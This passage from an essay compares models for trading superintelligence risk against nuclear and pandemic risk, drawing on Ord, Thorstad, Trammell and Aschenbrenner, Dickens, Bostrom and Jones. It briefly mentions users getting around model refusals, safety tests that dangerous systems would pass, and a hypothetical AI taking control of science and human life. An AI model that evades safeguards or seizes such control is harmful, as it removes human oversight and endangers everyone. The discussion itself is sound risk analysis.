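The example is rough, because the sources use different end dates and Ord includes outcomes other than extinction. But it shows that someone can be 99% confident in a set of estimates that favours the trade and still have reason to refuse the trade. The AI estimate rises about 200-fold, the pathogen estimate about fourfold, and the nuclear estimate hardly at all.

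A small chance of error matters much less for estimates in the middle of the range. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument for a 10% AI risk is flawed, the total can change by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The chance of error is surely much larger for a forecast about technology that nobody has built, but the error could be in either direction. Allowing for error also lowers estimates close to certainty. If someone puts the risk from superintelligence at 99%, but thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that her argument is flawed and a 10% risk if it is, she should put the total at about 90%.

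## Building superintelligence to end other risks

The case for accepting more risk from superintelligence to reduce nuclear and biological risk is strongest if superintelligence would be dangerous only once and could then make humanity permanently safe. Humanity would face one transition risk, and a superintelligence with good goals might then end state risks, such as nuclear war, that otherwise build up every year.

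*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) draws on Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* to argue that a safe superintelligence could reduce other existential risks. It could invent ways to deflect asteroids, or help people settle other planets so that civilization could outlast the Earth. It could also guide humanity through the invention of other dangerous technologies, which is a reason to develop it before them. If advanced biotechnology, nanotechnology and superintelligence each carried a one-time risk of 10%, and superintelligence came last, humanity would have a 72.9% chance of surviving all three. If superintelligence came first and removed the other two risks, the chance would be 90%. Hurrying to build superintelligence first would presumably make it more dangerous, but with these hypothetical figures, building it first is still better as long as its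 risk stays below 27.1%.

Some people argue that the risk of nuclear war alone justifies faster AI development. After the Cold War, trade and closer ties between national elites seemed to make war between great powers less likely, but then Russia invaded Ukraine and China returned to one-man rule. If the yearly risk of nuclear war never falls, one will eventually happen. On this view, a superhuman intelligence could find political settlements that humans can't, and governments would trust it because it would have no national interests.

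The last step is doubtful, since a particular country or company would have built the system and its rivals would have good reason to fear it. "Sooner or later" is also a weak reason to hurry. Ord's estimate of the existential risk from nuclear war is about 1 in 100,000 a year, which implies an average wait of 100,000 years. The argument needs either a much higher estimate or a reason not to delay superintelligence.

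### Temporary and permanent reductions

The break-even formula in the first section covers a single period. To see what happens when a reduction lasts, we can count the centuries that humanity can expect to survive. Let $S$ be the risk from superintelligence, which humanity runs once at the start, and let $r$ be the background risk in each century, here from nuclear war and engineered pandemics together. The expected number of completed centuries is

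$$(1-S)\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}(1-r)^i = (1-S)\,\frac{1-r}{r}$$

Ord's table gives $r = 3.43\%$ and $S = 10\%$. The trade doubles $S$ to 20%, and its value depends on how long the background risk stays low:

| Policy | Expected centuries |
|---|---|
| No trade | 25.3 |
| Background risk halved for one century | 22.9 |
| Background risk eliminated for one century | 23.3 |
| Background risk halved for eight centuries | 25.5 |
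| Background risk halved permanently | 45.8 |

The trade reduces expected survival by more than two centuries if the halving lasts one century, but adds about twenty centuries if the halving is permanent. With these figures, the halving has to last at least eight centuries for the trade to increase expected survival.

The philosopher David Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, uses the same kind of model, which he takes from Ord, and shows why a one-century reduction is worth so little. Leave superintelligence aside and let $V$ be the expected number of future centuries. Humanity gets through the first century with probability $1-r$, and then has that century and the same prospects as before. So $V = (1-r)(1+V)$, which means that $1+V = 1/r$. A policy that cuts the first century's risk by a fraction $f$ raises the chance of survival by $fr$, and therefore adds

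$$fr\times\frac{1}{r} = f$$

centuries. Halving the risk for one century adds half a century, and eliminating it adds one, whether the risk was 20% or 0.2%. If the risk is high, humanity probably won't last long afterwards anyway, and if it is low, there was little to remove. On Ord's figures, the halving lengthens the expected future from 28.2 centuries to 28.7. Doubling the risk from superintelligence cuts the chance of having that future from 90% to 80%, which costs far more.

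For a reduction in every century, Thorstad's formula gives a gain of

$$\frac{f}{1-f}\times\frac{1}{r}$$

centuries. A permanent halving adds 29 centuries if the background risk is 3.43% a century, but only five if it is 20%. Thorstad's main target is the belief that high existential risk makes reducing it astronomically valuable. In his model, a higher background risk makes even a permanent reduction less valuable, because more risk is left over to cut the future short.

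The break-even changes just as sharply as the number of centuries. If the halving lasts one century, the trade gains only if $S < r/2$, or 1.7%, the same condition as in the simple formula. If it is permanent, the condition becomes

$$S < \frac{1}{3-r}$$

or 33.7%. Ord's 10% for AI fails the first condition and easily meets the second. So does the 12% that the tournament's AI experts gave for a catastrophe, if we treat it as a risk of extinction. Whether the reduction is permanent therefore matters more here than the disagreements about Ord's estimates do.

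The one-century trade would do no better if later centuries were more valuable than this one, with more people living better lives. A more valuable future makes it more important to survive nuclear war and pandemics, but it makes surviving superintelligence more important by the same proportion. Either way, the trade leaves humanity with about 90% of the value it would otherwise have expected.

The result for a permanent halving is less solid than it looks. The background risk $r$ barely affects the condition $S < 1/(3-r)$, so under the model, the trade is worthwhile even when there is hardly any background risk to reduce. Suppose nuclear war and pandemics carried a combined risk of one in a million per century. Halving that permanently would double the expected future from one million centuries to two million, and would justify raising the risk of extinction by superintelligence from 30%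 to 60%. I doubt that many people would accept this, and they could reasonably refuse because they doubt that anyone could guarantee the lower risk for the next two million centuries.

The model also treats every century as equally valuable, assumes that an existential catastrophe leaves nothing of value, and keeps the background risk constant, although Ord's estimates are only for this century. Someone who cares mainly about the near future would reach a different answer from the same numbers, because with a permanent halving, humanity's chance of still existing is lower than without the trade for the first six centuries and higher after that.

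Permanent reductions in risk are also hard to achieve. A treaty or a disease-monitoring agency might last for a few centuries, but Thorstad doubts that institutions founded today would still be reducing risk in millions of years. Defenders of high estimates usually assume instead that we live in a "time of perils", in which risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. According to Harris, who summarizes the paper, Thorstad rejects three arguments for this assumption: that humanity will grow wiser, that richer societies will spend more on safety, and that settlements on other planets will protect us. The settlements, for instance, would do little against bioterrorism or hostile AI.

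Readers of that summary objected that Thorstad had left artificial general intelligence to a footnote, although it is the main reason many people expect the danger to pass. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, had claimed only that the arguments that don't appeal to AI are too weak to support that expectation. Someone who thinks a safe superintelligence would end the time of perils can therefore accept all of his mathematics, but still has to defend that prediction, which one commenter considered "severely unproven".

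### The cost of waiting

Even if superintelligence would make the world permanently safer, it doesn't follow that anyone should double its risk to get it sooner. The 45.8 centuries compares well with 25.3 because the 25.3 is for a world in which the background risk never falls. But people who refuse to hurry may build superintelligence later, after more safety work. Suppose they wait a century, face the full 3.43% background risk during that time, and then build a superintelligence with a 10% risk instead of 20%. If it halves the background risk from then on, humanity can expect about 50.8 centuries, which is more than the 45.8 from hurrying, even though the permanent reduction starts a century later.

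We can work out when a delay is worthwhile. Assume that a safe superintelligence would end all the other risks. If people build it now, humanity reaches safety with probability $1-S$. If they wait a year, humanity must first survive a yearly background risk $h$, but the risk from superintelligence falls by some amount $d$. Waiting is better if

$$(1-h)(1-S+d) > 1-S$$

Since $h$ is small, this is nearly the same as

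$$d > h(1-S)$$

The background risk is multiplied by $1-S$ because a catastrophe during the delay causes no additional loss in the futures that superintelligence would have destroyed anyway.

Ord's figures for nuclear war and engineered pandemics imply a combined risk of about 0.035% a year. With $S$ at 10%, waiting a year is worthwhile if it lowers $S$ by more than about 0.031 percentage points. Hurrying that raised $S$ from 10% to 20% would be justified only if the safer version would take more than about 337 years to arrive.

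McAleese reaches a similar conclusion with different estimates. He guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. He thinks the risk might have exceeded 90% if nobody had worked on alignment (giving AI the goals its makers intend), but some work had been done. His estimate is higher than Ord's 10% because Ord's figure assumes much more work. He guesses that each year of research would remove about one percentage point, so alignment would take about 50 years to solve.

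For comparison, McAleese adds up Ord's figures for existential risk from natural disasters, nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage, and gets about 0.003% a year. A one-year delay would therefore reduce the risk from AI by roughly 300 times as much as it would increase these other risks. Even a thousand-year delay would add only about three percentage points to them.

This comparison leaves out engineered pandemics. McAleese counts them separately, with Ord's unforeseen and other human-made dangers, as one-time risks that arrive with new technologies. Together they come to about 8% this century, close to the 10% for AI, and McAleese regards them as the best reason to hurry. Spread evenly over the century, they raise the total background risk to about 0.09% a year. At $S = 50\%$, a year's delay then has to lower the AI risk by more than 0.045 percentage points to be worthwhile,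 and McAleese's estimate of one point is still more than 20 times that. Spreading the risk evenly may be misleading, though, because the risk in the next few years could be far higher than the average if somebody were about to make a civilization-ending pathogen easy to build.

The estimate of one percentage point a year is also the least supported number in the model. McAleese assumes that the risk falls in a straight line, arguing that progress might slow as researchers solve the easier problems, but that their growing numbers and better knowledge of the relevant AI systems might compensate. But reducing the risk from 2% to 1% could well be much harder than reducing it from 50% to 49%. The assumption matters a great deal for deciding when to stop waiting, though it matters little at first because the gain from waiting would be large on almost any curve.

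The forum model of AGI deployment risk, which supplied the 0.1% background rate in the first section, instead assumes that the danger from AI falls by a constant proportion each year. If that proportion is $k$, a year's wait lowers $S$ by about $kS$, and the delay rule implies that people should build superintelligence once

$$S < \frac{h}{h+k}$$

The table gives this threshold for several rates:

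| Yearly background risk | AI risk falls by 10% a year | AI risk falls by 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.035% (Ord's nuclear and pandemic figures) | 0.35% | 3.4% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9.1% |
| 1% | 9.1% | 50% |

So a risk of a few per cent can be a rational gamble if safety research is slow or the background risk is high. As long as the background risk stays above some minimum, the gamble eventually becomes worth taking whatever the other figures are, because waiting for ever would mean certain extinction. But the wait can be long. If the starting risk is 10% and falls by 10% a year, and the background risk matches Ord's figures, people should wait about 32 years before building.

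A threshold of 50% would require either very slow safety research or a very large background risk. Martin Hellman estimates the risk of large-scale nuclear war at about 1% a year, but the relevant background risk may be lower because most people might survive such a war. If one large nuclear war in ten permanently ended civilization, that risk would be 0.1% a year.

A single government might accept more risk than humanity should, because its own destruction is more likely than everyone's. If the chance that a superintelligence would kill everyone were falling by 10% a year, a government that put its own yearly risk of destruction at 1% would launch once that chance reached 9.1%. For humanity as a whole, with a background risk of 0.1% a year, the limit would be 1%. A new safety technique that cut the risk from 12% to 8% might therefore persuade the government to launch while the risk was still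 much too high for everyone else. In the model, however, the government would have launched anyway after about three years, once the risk had fallen to 9.1%, so the technique would do harm only if something else, such as a treaty, would have stopped the launch in the meantime.

### Speed and cumulative risk

The delay rule assumes that waiting makes superintelligence safer and leaves the yearly background risk as it is. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, question the usual view of technological speed with a model in which the background risk depends on how advanced technology is. Let $A$ be the level of technology, $\dot A$ the speed at which it advances, and $\delta(A)$ the yearly risk of catastrophe at that level. The cumulative risk is

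$$X = \int \delta(A_t)\,dt = \int \frac{\delta(A)}{\dot A}\,dA$$

and the chance of never suffering a catastrophe is $e^{-X}$. The second form of the integral adds up risk by level of technology instead of by year. Faster progress increases $\dot A$ and so reduces the time that humanity spends at each dangerous level, a point Bostrom made informally in 2014. If a stage with a yearly risk of 0.1% lasts a century, humanity has a 90.5% chance of getting through it. If progress is twice as fast, the stage takes 50 years and the chance is 95.1%.

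Acceleration can increase short-term risk by bringing a riskier stage forward, but on these assumptions it can't increase total risk. If technology eventually becomes safe enough, acceleration brings people to safety sooner, and if it never does, a catastrophe is certain at any speed. Stopping technological progress would be the worst choice, because humanity would be stuck with the present yearly risk forever. Returning to the technology of 1924 might make the next few years safer, but people would then have to live through the invention of nuclear weapons again.

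This model doesn't show that technology will ever become safe, so Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a planner who decides how much consumption to give up for safety. As people grow richer, they value extra spending less and staying alive more, so the planner spends a growing share on safety. Risk first rises with technology and then falls, as pollution does in some economic models. Humanity has a chance of surviving forever only if the value of extra consumption declines fast enough, a condition they consider consistent with evidence from economics.

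They illustrate this with a yearly risk of 0.1% today, which gives a 65% chance of long-run survival. A sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. The gain would disappear if the leap also raised a separate, one-time superintelligence risk from 10% to 11%. Doubling that risk to 20% would lower the chance of survival by about ten times as much as the leap raised it.

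Acceleration may also fail to reduce the risk from superintelligence. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider risks that come from developing new technology rather than having it, and model the yearly risk as proportional to $\dot A^{\zeta}$, where $\dot A$ is the speed of development. Doubling the speed multiplies the yearly risk by $2^{\zeta}$ and halves the number of years, so the total risk changes by a factor of $2^{\zeta-1}$. If $\zeta$ is 1, speed doesn't affect the total risk, just as firing the same number of shots more quickly in Russian roulette doesn't change the odds. If $\zeta$ is below 1, going faster reduces the total risk. If developing superintelligence twice as fast would double its total risk, then $\zeta$ is 2.

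Good policy can make even that acceptable in the model. A planner who is already spending on safety responds to faster progress by spending more, and a short acceleration then lowers the total risk if

$$\zeta < 1 + \frac{\beta}{\gamma-1}$$

where $\beta$ measures how strongly the risk responds to safety policy and $\gamma$ how quickly extra consumption loses its value. In the authors' illustration, $\beta$ is 2 and $\gamma$ is 1.5, so the limit is 5 and a $\zeta$ of 2 passes easily. But in the same illustration the planner starts giving up consumption for safety only about 25 years from now. Until then the limit is 1, and a $\zeta$ of 2 fails. The authors also say that the formula exaggerates how cheaply one safety measure can cover many dangerous projects at once. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases protects against every laboratory, but each laboratory needs its own safety equipment.

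In slides for a talk the following January, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) listed what someone would have to believe to prefer faster AI development on these grounds. AI would have to speed up technology across the board, the risk could not grow much faster than in proportion to speed, and policymakers would have to balance consumption and safety well. If all three conditions hold, faster development reduces the total risk, so even somebody who cares only about that risk would prefer it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that this has no bearing on how strictly governments should regulate the use of AI, or on whether to slow down particular branches of it.

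The condition about policymakers is hard to meet. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve over time regardless of how technology changes. Let the yearly risk be technology multiplied by $(1+t)^{-2}$, the effect of safety measures after $t$ years. If technology grows like $(1+t)^{0.5}$, the cumulative risk is 2 and humanity has a 13.5% chance of surviving forever. If it grows like $(1+t)^{1.5}$, the cumulative risk is infinite and the chance is zero. Legislatures and safety agencies probably fall somewhere between this example and the ideal planner, because they react to new dangers but AI could easily advance faster than they can respond.

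In the December 2025 version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) make the more careful claim that the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically above zero and may well be high. Faster growth makes people both richer and safer until it reaches that rate, after which they have to choose between wealth and safety. This is a good argument against halting all technology indefinitely, but it leaves open whether a world racing to build superintelligence is already above the safest rate.

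### Biological risk before the protection arrives

Engineered pandemics make up almost all of the background risk on Ord's figures, so the trade depends on superintelligence reducing that risk. In *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026), Michael Dickens argues that AI would increase it first. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but users find ways around the refusals, and at least one competitor will probably release a model with weaker safeguards. Dickens thinks even perfect refusals would not solve the problem, because AI speeds up biology in general and he sees no way to advance the whole science while withholding only the parts that would help someone design a pathogen.

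Dickens believes nobody in 2026 knows how to make a disease that would kill everyone, but that people would probably learn within a hundred years even without AI. If AI does a century of research in ten years, a malicious scientist could have the knowledge by 2036 without asking an AI system for help. Biological risk in 2036 would then be higher than in a world where AI had stopped improving.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner could agree with all of this and still favour acceleration, because their model allows yearly risk to rise for a while if total risk falls. Suppose slow progress means a century at a yearly risk of 0.1%, or a total of about 9.5%. If AI fits that century's progress into a decade and yearly risk stays the same, the total is only 1%. If yearly risk rises tenfold, the total is about the same as with slow progress, and if it rises further, acceleration increases total risk. Dickens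 concedes that AI scientists might be safer than human ones for a given amount of research, but he worries that everyone else would have a tenth of the time to notice dangers and prepare for them. This is the case where safety measures progress with calendar time.

Dickens also argues that it doesn't matter here whether defence against pathogens is easier than attack, because the ability to cause extinction would rise from zero to something above zero either way. That is true, but the trade depends on how much the risk would rise, which might be very little if vaccines and air filters improved as quickly as the means of attack. One reader replied that for decades a state with 100 million dollars may have been able to build a world-ending pathogen, and that none has wanted to. On this view the danger comes from small groups that do want to end the world, as the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo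 did, so the risk depends on how much AI would help them.

Another reader pointed to computer security, where AI appears to have helped defenders first. Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding software flaws, could have been a powerful weapon, but its gradual release gave defenders time to repair them. The reader who gave the 100-million-dollar figure replied that biology may be different. Software companies can send out a repair in days, whereas defending against a plague means protecting a whole population and perhaps the natural environment too, and he thought the United States was less prepared for a pandemic than before Covid. He also complained that Dickens's argument would have ruled out the internet, which he guessed had at least quadrupled the risk from engineered pathogens. This objection seems weaker to me. The internet's many benefits could justify some extra risk,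 but nobody defended it as a way to prevent pandemics, which is the claim about AI that Dickens disputes.

In a randomized laboratory trial published in February 2026, 5.2% of novices with access to AI models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without. This is mildly reassuring about the risk that AI helps beginners cause a pandemic. But so few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a real effect, and the models were from mid-2025. The trial also didn't test trained biologists, and Dickens's main argument is about what they could do with more advanced science, even without direct help from AI.

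A temporary rise in biological risk would not by itself overturn the case for a permanent reduction. Suppose that AI made engineered pandemics ten times as likely for 20 years, and that superintelligence then permanently halved the background risk. On Ord's figures, the extra danger would lower humanity's chance of surviving by about 6%, and the expected future would fall from 45.8 centuries to roughly 43, still far more than the 25.3 without the trade. The rise matters much more to someone who wants to hurry to escape biological risk in the next few decades, because AI might increase that risk during the same period.

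Keeping people safe afterwards may be a bigger problem for superintelligence. Dickens argues that as long as humans can use advanced biology freely, some of them can use it to make weapons. To prevent this, an AI system would have to control all scientific work, and perhaps most of human life. The danger would be smallest if superintelligence took control soon after AI began to speed up biology, but this would leave people very little time to make sure it had good goals. Slower progress would give them more time, but also prolong the period in which AI makes pathogens easier to build.

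Under Ord's definition, a permanent dystopia is an existential catastrophe even if nobody dies. Some of the futures counted as safe in the model could therefore be existential catastrophes. If more than about 45% of the futures counted as safe were as bad as extinction, the trade would be a net loss even if it halved the risk permanently. Dickens may exaggerate how much control safety requires, since permanently halving the risk is a much more modest goal than eliminating it. Governments already restrict access to dangerous materials without controlling all of science, and an AI system might help them do it better.

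If it can, they may not need superintelligence for this. Another reader of Dickens's essay suggested directing AI towards narrow defensive work, such as detecting new diseases and watching for early signs that someone is building a weapon. This is close to what Bostrom calls differential technological development, slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. McAleese prefers it to a race, but warns that it would require a degree of international coordination that may be hard to achieve. On Ord's figures, permanently halving the risk from engineered pandemics, with nuclear risk unchanged and superintelligence risk still at 10%, would give humanity about 50 expected centuries, four more than the trade would at its best.

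## Nick Bostrom's comparison in years of life

About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from ageing and disease. The comparisons so far leave out these deaths because humanity survives them. Bostrom includes them in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, where he measures a policy by how many more years the people now alive can expect to live. A hostile superintelligence would cut those lives short, but a safe one might cure ageing. He therefore compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who may die during surgery but will soon die anyway without it. He rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette because people can safely decline to play that game.

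This is a person-affecting view, which counts the interests of people who already exist but not those of people who might be born later.

### The simplest model

Worldwide, life expectancy at birth is about 73 years and the median age is a little over 30, so Bostrom estimates that the average person has about 40 more years to live without superintelligence. He supposes that with a safe superintelligence, medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07% of those 20-year-olds die each year, and if that rate stayed constant, a person could expect to live about 1,400 more years.

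If launching superintelligence immediately would kill everyone with probability $x$, it raises life expectancy compared with never launching it when

$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40$$

or when $x$ is below about 97%. Because 1,400 years is 35 times 40, even a one-in-35 chance of the longer life is worth as much on this scale as the certainty of the shorter one.

The limit would fall to 33% if superintelligence added only 20 years of life, or to 67% if life afterwards were also twice as good. It would stay high even if the cure for ageing would probably fail. If a safe superintelligence had only a one-in-ten chance of giving people 1,400 years and otherwise left lifespans unchanged, people could still expect 176 years on average after a safe launch, and the limit would be 77%.

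### The trade in years of life

A remaining life expectancy of 40 years corresponds to a 2.5% chance of dying each year. Ord's figures for nuclear war and engineered pandemics add up to about 0.035% a year, roughly a seventieth of that. If we treat his existential catastrophes as killing everyone, permanently halving both risks would lengthen the average person's life by about three months. Doubling superintelligence risk from 10% to 20% would shorten it by about four years, even if superintelligence did nothing for longevity. An increase in superintelligence risk of about 0.7 percentage points would therefore cancel the gain from halving the other two risks. The break-even was 1.7 points when we counted catastrophes over a century, and it is lower here because most people now alive won't live for another century.

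The result changes if a safe superintelligence, launched at once, cures ageing:

| Assumption | Life expectancy without the trade | With the trade |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence does not lengthen life | 35.5 years | 31.8 years |
| It cures ageing, and the halving lasts a century | 846 years | 765 years |
| It cures ageing, and the halving is permanent | 846 years | 900 years |

Once ageing is cured, nuclear war and pandemics make up about a third of the remaining risk of death, so people who expect to live for centuries have much more to gain from permanently reducing those risks. But curing ageing adds far more years of life than reducing them does. A superintelligence with a 20% risk that cured ageing but did not reduce nuclear or biological risk would still give people about 752 expected years of life, compared with 39 if nobody ever built it.

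The choice of scale matters even more for someone deciding whether to hurry. Suppose people can launch superintelligence now at a 20% risk or wait for a version with a 10% risk. When the only danger in waiting was Ord's risk from nuclear war and pandemics, hurrying made sense if the safer version was more than 337 years away. Measured in years of life, with Bostrom's figures of 40 and 1,400 years, hurrying makes sense if the safer version is more than about five years away. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives, that threshold rises to about 22 years.

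Nuclear and biological risk look small here partly because Ord's figures leave out wars and pandemics from which humanity recovers. Deaths in those events also count when the measure is years of life, and a war that kills half of humanity is about half as bad as extinction. If Martin Hellman is right that the chance of a large nuclear war is 1% a year, and such a war would kill half of all people, the threat adds half a percentage point to everyone's yearly risk of death. Halving that added risk would give the average person about three more years of life, and the break-even would rise to 7.7% even without any gain in longevity.

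Counting deaths also gives the severity weights that the earlier calculations had to assume. On the tournament superforecasters' figures, the trade was a gain only if extinction was less than 1.8 times as bad as a catastrophe with survivors. Measured in life-years, a typical catastrophe with survivors would have to kill more than about 55% of humanity for the trade to be a gain. The tournament's threshold for a catastrophe was 10%, and many of the wars and pandemics the forecasters had in mind would presumably kill far fewer than half.

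### When to launch

The 97% limit applies to a choice between now and never. Bostrom's later models allow people to wait while researchers make superintelligence safer. If the risk falls steadily at a continuous rate $r$, and the yearly risk of death is $m_0$ before a safe launch and $m_1$ after it, people can expect to live longest if they launch once the risk from superintelligence is below

$$\frac{m_0-m_1}{m_0+r}$$

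If the risk falls by 10% a year, this threshold is 18.6%, compared with 0.35% when only nuclear war and pandemics counted as harms of waiting.

The table gives the best delay in Bostrom's models if the risk falls by 10% a year. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption added | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety progress only | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
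| Future years count 3% less for each year of delay | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life after launch is twice as good | No delay | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Extra years lose value as life gets longer | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting favours a longer wait because most of the gain from superintelligence lies centuries away. A better quality of life favours an earlier launch, but with these rates of discounting and safety progress, immediate launch is best only if the risk is below about 34%, however good life would become. Above that, the yearly improvement in people's chance of reaching the better life outweighs their chance of dying while they wait.

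The last row reflects that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them. Ten more years matter more to someone who would otherwise live another 30 than to someone who would otherwise live another 1,390. Bostrom takes the size of this effect from health economics studies, and including it lengthens the best delay by only a year or two in these cases. But those studies covered lives of ordinary length, so they are weak evidence of how much people would value their thousandth year.

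The best delay is longest when safety research reduces the risk at an intermediate rate. With a starting risk of 50% and no discounting, people should wait less than two years if the risk falls by 90% a year, because the work is soon done. They should wait about nine years if it falls by 10% a year. If it falls by 1% a year, they should not wait at all, because too many people would die before the research made much difference.

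A more detailed model separates the time before anyone can build AGI from a deliberate pause afterwards. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI becomes possible, when researchers can study the real system and use it to help them. In his examples, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for a short time, then 25%, and eventually only 2%. The best pause is then often a few months or years. In some cases, people should hurry towards AGI so that they reach this productive period sooner.

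The advice depends on researchers being able to control a dangerous system while they study it, and on somebody being willing to stop at the most profitable moment. Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer gives up some of its lead, because it would end on its own when competitors caught up. He fears that a government ban could become permanent or push development into military programmes or less cautious countries. He also fears that computers would keep improving during a ban, making progress more sudden once it ended.

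He also considers safety tests that can reveal how dangerous a system is. If such tests exist, people do better when the launch date depends on the results than when it is fixed in advance. But the tests in his model are so crude that a system with a 20% chance of killing everyone would pass four times out of five.

Bostrom also models a case where AI makes the world more dangerous just before the launch of superintelligence, for example by spreading bioweapons or setting off a major war. He doubles the yearly risk of death from 2.5% to 5% and finds that the best pause becomes only modestly shorter. The added 2.5 percentage points are about 70 times Ord's combined figure for nuclear war and pandemics, so plausible disagreements about that figure would hardly change the length of the best pause.

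A medical breakthrough could affect the comparison much more. Bostrom estimates that if people expected treatments to slow age-related decline by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years for a safer superintelligence would expose them to no more risk of death than waiting ten years does now. He thinks narrower AI might produce such treatments but does not estimate how likely that is. The omission matters because the case for accepting a high risk assumes that people have no other way to live much longer.

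The best date also differs between people. Those who are old, ill or poor have less to lose from an early launch, and many of them won't live to see a safer one. Bostrom argues that a policy giving extra weight to the worse off should therefore favour an earlier date. It would favour a later date if people who reach about 70 have already had a full life, because the young would then have the most to lose. He rejects this view, arguing that extra years seem less valuable in old age mainly because old people are often ill and lonely. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would have given up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people want to go on living, but the study didn't measure how large a risk to everyone else they would accept.

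### Charles Jones's economic model

AI could also increase wealth, and the economist Charles Jones asked how much extinction risk that could justify. In the simplest model in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% yearly risk of killing everyone. A year of life in the United States is worth about six times the average person's yearly consumption.

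The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which Jones measures with a number, $\gamma$. If $\gamma$ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, and people should use the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If $\gamma$ is 2, well-being approaches an upper limit as people get richer, and they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk. If the AI is twice as dangerous, with a yearly risk of 2%, they should not use it in either case.

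A second model treats extinction as a risk that people run once, at the start. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table gives the highest risk worth accepting:

| Value of $\gamma$ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Jones finds the top row unappealing because, when $\gamma$ is 1 or less, infinite wealth justifies any risk short of certain extinction. In the other rows, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, but longer lives justify a large one. He explains that lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units", since both affect how long people live, while a rich person gains little from more wealth. When $\gamma$ is 2, halving mortality would justify a risk of about 26% even with no extra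 growth, so longevity accounts for nearly all of the 29%.

If $\gamma$ is 2 and AI brings only wealth, a superintelligence risk of 10% is already too high to justify developing AI, and a risk of 20% is worse. If AI also halves mortality, developing it is better than doing without it even at a risk of 20%, though a risk of 10% would be better. Permanently halving the nuclear and pandemic risks that Ord estimates would by itself justify only about 0.9 percentage points of extra risk from superintelligence.

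Jones's calculation includes people not yet born. Giving them more weight lowers the acceptable risk if AI brings only wealth, because more is at stake. But if AI halves mortality, the acceptable risk rises above 90% in one of his examples, since every later generation would also live longer. This increase depends on later generations having no safer way to get longer lives. Jones leaves out safety research and acknowledges that it might be best to delay AI until the risk is lower. Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* to include the option of a pause. After correcting an error in the code in August 2025, he reported that pausing is best under some of the assumptions he tested.

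### Objections and Bostrom's replies

Some readers took the simplest model as an argument for accepting a 97% risk of extinction. Bostrom replied to one of them that the model was "not meant to show" that such a risk is acceptable. It shows only that launching would raise life expectancy under the stated assumptions, and it ignores matters such as fairness and the declining value of extra years. Bostrom also states in the paper that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

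The same reader raised a harder problem. Bostrom allows that the risk in his model could instead be the share of humanity expected to die. Killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years would then be as good as a 97% chance that everyone dies. Most people would find that bargain horrible, but the gamble with extinction seems worse because the bargain leaves survivors who could have descendants. Bostrom answered that deliberately killing people may be wrong in a way that allowing technology to progress is not, and that the bargain would produce very unequal outcomes. Those are good reasons to reject the bargain, but they don't make the gamble better. Jones acknowledges a similar limitation in his own model, where losing a tenth of the population is as bad as a one-in-ten chance of extinction.

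In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects that people care about more than their own well-being. He suspects that most people would find it absurd to be asked what chance of an AI apocalypse they would accept in order to live to 1,000. Whether or not he is right about that, many people certainly want their families to be safe and humanity to continue. Bostrom's paper does consider concern for relatives, but he thinks it roughly cancels out, since a grandmother might prefer to wait for her grandchildren's sake while they might prefer to hurry for hers. He said humanity's survival belonged in a separate analysis, but it seems to belong in this one too, since the people who want humanity to survive are alive now.

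Häggström also objects that the paper does not address consent. He thinks that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, but that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. The comparison with surgery strengthens this objection, because a heart patient normally decides whether to have the operation, while a company that launched superintelligence would expose eight billion people to the risk, including many who would have refused.

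His main complaint is that Bostrom considers only people alive today, after years of influential work on the importance of future generations. He worries that policymakers will treat the results as advice, while Bostrom can say that he was only working out what one moral view implies. Bostrom has replied that he does not think this view is the whole truth, but that it may be part of a better one. Bostrom also said that governments in practice give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now.

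Giving even a little weight to future generations can make a large difference. One reader considered what would happen if people were willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of those generations. If the risk started at 20% and fell by 10% a year, they could wait about 11 years instead of eight months, and would launch superintelligence at a risk of about 6.4% instead of 18.6%.

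## Accepting more nuclear risk to reduce another danger

Nuclear explosives could push an approaching asteroid off course, but keeping them ready for this might make nuclear war more likely. In *Risk-Risk Tradeoff Analysis of Nuclear Explosives for Asteroid Deflection*, Baum (2019) asked whether the protection would be worth that risk, using risk-risk analysis, which counts both the risk that a policy lowers and the risks it raises. The same method can be applied to proposals that would risk a nuclear war to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

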